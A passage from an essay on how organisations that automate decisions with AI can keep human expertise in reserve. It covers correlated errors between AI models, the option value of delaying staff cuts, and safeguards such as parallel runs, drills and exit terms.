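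An organisation that is rebuilding because its AI was wrong faces a further difficulty, since recruits could learn the same mistakes from the AI or from the old files. Frimpong describes how an AI's classifications enter an organisation's records and remain there after the system has gone. A recruit who learns from ten years of past decisions could learn the fault the organisation was trying to remove. The organisation would first have to identify the unreliable records, which takes people who can recognise the fault.

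So AI is most helpful as a teacher when an organisation is rebuilding its staff for reasons unrelated to the AI's judgement. If a new law requires human decisions, or the organisation needs more people, an accurate AI tutor could save it a lot of time.

### Another AI as the fallback

An organisation could also keep a second vendor's AI in reserve. If the first vendor's service goes down, the second might take over the same day, at far less cost than keeping a team of idle experts. This will often be the better choice for ordinary outages.

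Using a second AI to check the first works less well if the first has bad judgement, because the second may share it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

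Other studies find the same problem to different degrees. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

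Buying from a different company isn't a reliable solution. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that AI judges from different providers made errors about as similar as those from the same provider. In the fact-checking experiments of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a second stage helped more when its errors differed more from the first judge's. Replacing the first judge with the second stage raised accuracy by 10 points where their errors were least similar and by 3 points where they were most similar. This pattern comes from only six arrangements of models, but it suggests testing how much the models' errors overlap instead of relying on the brand.

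A second model can still be very useful. In one pairing of small, older models in *Correction and Corruption* (2026), the second model corrected 263 wrong answers and made only 10 right ones wrong. The important comparison is between a second AI and a person, who also makes mistakes.

Suppose an AI misses 10 percent of the errors in a set of decisions, and the organisation adds a second checker. If the two checkers miss shares *p* and *q* of the errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). The table uses invented correlations of 0.6 for a second AI and 0.2 for a person.

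| Second checker | Misses on its own | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent AI | 10% | 1.0% |
| Similar AI | 10% | 6.4% |
| Similar but better AI | 5% | 4.4% |
| Practised person | 25% | 5.1% |
| Person out of practice | 50% | 8.0% |

The practised person misses two and a half times as many errors as the similar AI but is still the better second checker, because the person's mistakes differ from the first AI's. A sufficiently better AI is a better second checker than either. The out-of-practice person is the worst choice in the table, so an organisation that keeps paying human reviewers but lets their skills decline may get very little benefit from them.

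People can also make results worse by overruling an AI that was right. Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was the stronger partner. They also cite a trial in which access to a language model didn't improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. Maintaining a human reserve is therefore a poor reason to require a person to approve every decision. People would often be more useful deciding a sample of cases independently and investigating where they and the AI disagree.

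### What a human reserve is worth

Keeping staff is partly a way to keep a choice open. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker who may learn something later should count the loss of flexibility against any irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher called the benefit of staying flexible "quasi-option value". *Metis AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI and notes that ordinary expected-value calculations tend to leave this benefit out.

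Suppose an office employs 100 adjudicators at a total cost of $10m a year. It has new software with an 80 percent chance of working. If the software works, replacing the staff will save another $40m in later years. If it doesn't and the staff have already gone, the harm and the rebuilding will cost $60m.

Cutting the staff now has an expected value of $10m + 0.8 × $40m − 0.2 × $60m, or $30m. If the office first runs the software alongside its staff for a year to find out whether it works, and cuts them only if it does, the expected value is 0.8 × $40m, or $32m. Learning first avoids a 20% chance of losing $60m, which is worth $12m, but gives up the $10m in salaries the office would have saved that year.

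| Assumption | Cut now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Failure costs $60m and the trial reveals it | $30m | $32m |
| Failure costs only $5m | $41m | $32m |
| Failure costs $60m and the trial detects it half the time | $30m | $26m |

The second row shows why it matters so much whether a cut is hard to reverse. If an office can cheaply rehire people, as Commonwealth Bank could, it should often just try the software and see whether it works. The third row limits the case for waiting, which is only worthwhile if the organisation learns something. Paying two sets of costs for a year while nobody examines the results is worse than cutting immediately.

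After the cut, the office can still keep some people in reserve as insurance. Suppose 20 adjudicators cost $2m a year in total and would reduce the loss from a failure from $60m to $15m. They would save $45m per failure, so the reserve pays for itself if the yearly chance of failure is above 2/45, or about 4.4 percent, which is roughly one failure every 22 or 23 years.

Different assumptions give very different answers:

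| Situation | Loss avoided | Yearly chance of failure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $45m | 4.4% |
| The reserve is out of practice and only cuts the loss to $40m | $20m | 10% |
| A second AI has already cut the loss to $25m | $10m | 20% |
| The organisation bears only 30% of the harm | $13.5m | 15% |
| The profession has shrunk, so failure without a reserve costs $100m | $85m | 2.4% |

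More reliable AI weakens the case for a reserve most when nothing else changes. If the chance of failure fell from 6 to 3 percent a year, the reserve in the original example would go from a good investment to a bad one. But organisations usually give reliable software more work and keep fewer people, which increases the loss from a failure. If the chance of failure halves and the avoidable loss doubles, the reserve is worth the same as before.

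The row about shared harm probably matters most for public agencies. Claimants suffer most of the harm from wrong refusals, so a reserve that benefits the public can look wasteful to the agency. The same effect appears in Gan and Gan's model, where an organisation that paid for all the harm detected 50 percent of errors when its checker first failed, and one that paid for 30 percent detected only 23 percent.

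An organisation could instead set a minimum standard for human skill, without having to estimate the chance of a rare failure. In Gan and Gan's model, requiring people to always be able to detect at least half of errors without the checker raised costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker. The rule added nothing to costs for the two organisations with weaker checkers, because they already kept enough skill to meet it.

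Some organisations need no human reserve because they can stop work until the AI is back. An agency that collects old debts can usually wait a few months, unlike one that pays people's rent.

### Safeguards and their costs

The most obvious safeguard is to run the AI in parallel with the existing staff, which is expensive because the organisation pays for both. This should catch common faults quickly, but the office has to process about 3,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one example of a fault that affects 1 case in 1,000. Somebody still has to recognise the fault, so staff should record their own decision before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to stop people anchoring on the AI's answer.

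A parallel run also tests the AI while the staff are at their most skilled. It can't show how well they will supervise the AI after five years of doing little else, so they will still need practice afterwards.

Keeping a share of cases for people deals with that directly. Tomašev and colleagues propose occasionally giving people tasks that the AI would otherwise do, even though this is slightly inefficient. The nuclear industry has a much firmer rule. Gan and Gan report that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active, which is about 11 percent of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning.

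Nobody has shown that 11 percent is the right figure for an adjudicator. The mix of cases probably matters as much as the number, because an office that keeps only easy cases for people won't preserve the skill it needs in a crisis. Keeping cases for people may also be unfair if the AI decides better than they do, since some claimants would get worse decisions for the sake of staff training. The office could reduce this problem by having the AI check each decision after the person has made it.

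The size of the reserve determines how quickly an office can grow again. If one experienced adjudicator can teach three recruits and training takes two years, these are the numbers the office could have, ignoring anyone who leaves:

| People kept from an original 100 | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

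Increasing the number of people from 5 to 25 saves four years. A further increase to 50 saves no more time, though it would leave more people free to decide claims during the rebuilding.

Drills can show whether the reserve still has the skill. An organisation can switch the AI off for a day, or plant known errors and count how many the staff catch. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones can separate a team that catches half of errors from one that catches 90 percent. It can't reliably detect a small decline from one period to the next, so the organisation needs larger tests or several years of results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the same data to monitor and punish staff, who would then have a reason to perform for the test.

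An organisation should also record how much practice people get. In 2013, the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator lacked a good way to know how often pilots did so.

In Gan and Gan's model, a cheaper measure for an emergency is to flag more cases as suspicious. When the organisation with the best checker accepted false alarms on 20 percent of sound cases instead of 5 percent, it detected 50.6 percent of errors at the start of an interruption, more than double the previous rate. In a benefits office, this would delay many more honest claimants, so it could only be a temporary solution.

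Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose a warning when AI does at least 80 percent of a process, measured by time. This share is easy to calculate, and the warning should stop managers from automating a whole department one harmless-looking task at a time. However, the warning does not apply if regulation requires a human at any step. A drill would be most informative for those processes, because the person the law requires may no longer know the work.

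Exit terms are easy to include in a contract, but they help an agency less with an AI vendor than with a company like Indiana's contractors. The agency can demand its data, a record of every decision and continued access to the old model during a handover, but not experienced staff whom the vendor never employed. Frimpong proposes that an organisation withdrawing an AI should preserve a record of the decisions the AI influenced, repair the harm, let people contest their cases and name someone responsible for the aftermath. These steps would help the people the system had treated badly, and the records would help whoever had to train its replacements.

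Insurers might help private firms pay for all this. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models professional firms that promise to compensate clients if the AI makes a mistake that nobody catches. A firm with practised staff expects to pay out less often, so it can afford a larger promise, and clients can take the promise as a sign of competence. The insurer can inspect training logs, drills and staffing, which clients rarely see. In the model, extra insurance money without such inspections does not widen the range of jobs for which one promise can distinguish a competent firm from an incompetent one.

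Public agencies would have less reason to prove that their staff are still competent, because claimants can't switch to another unemployment agency the way clients can switch accountants. Auditors or legislators would have to demand that proof, in the form of training logs and drill results, and pay for the staff who do the training and drills.
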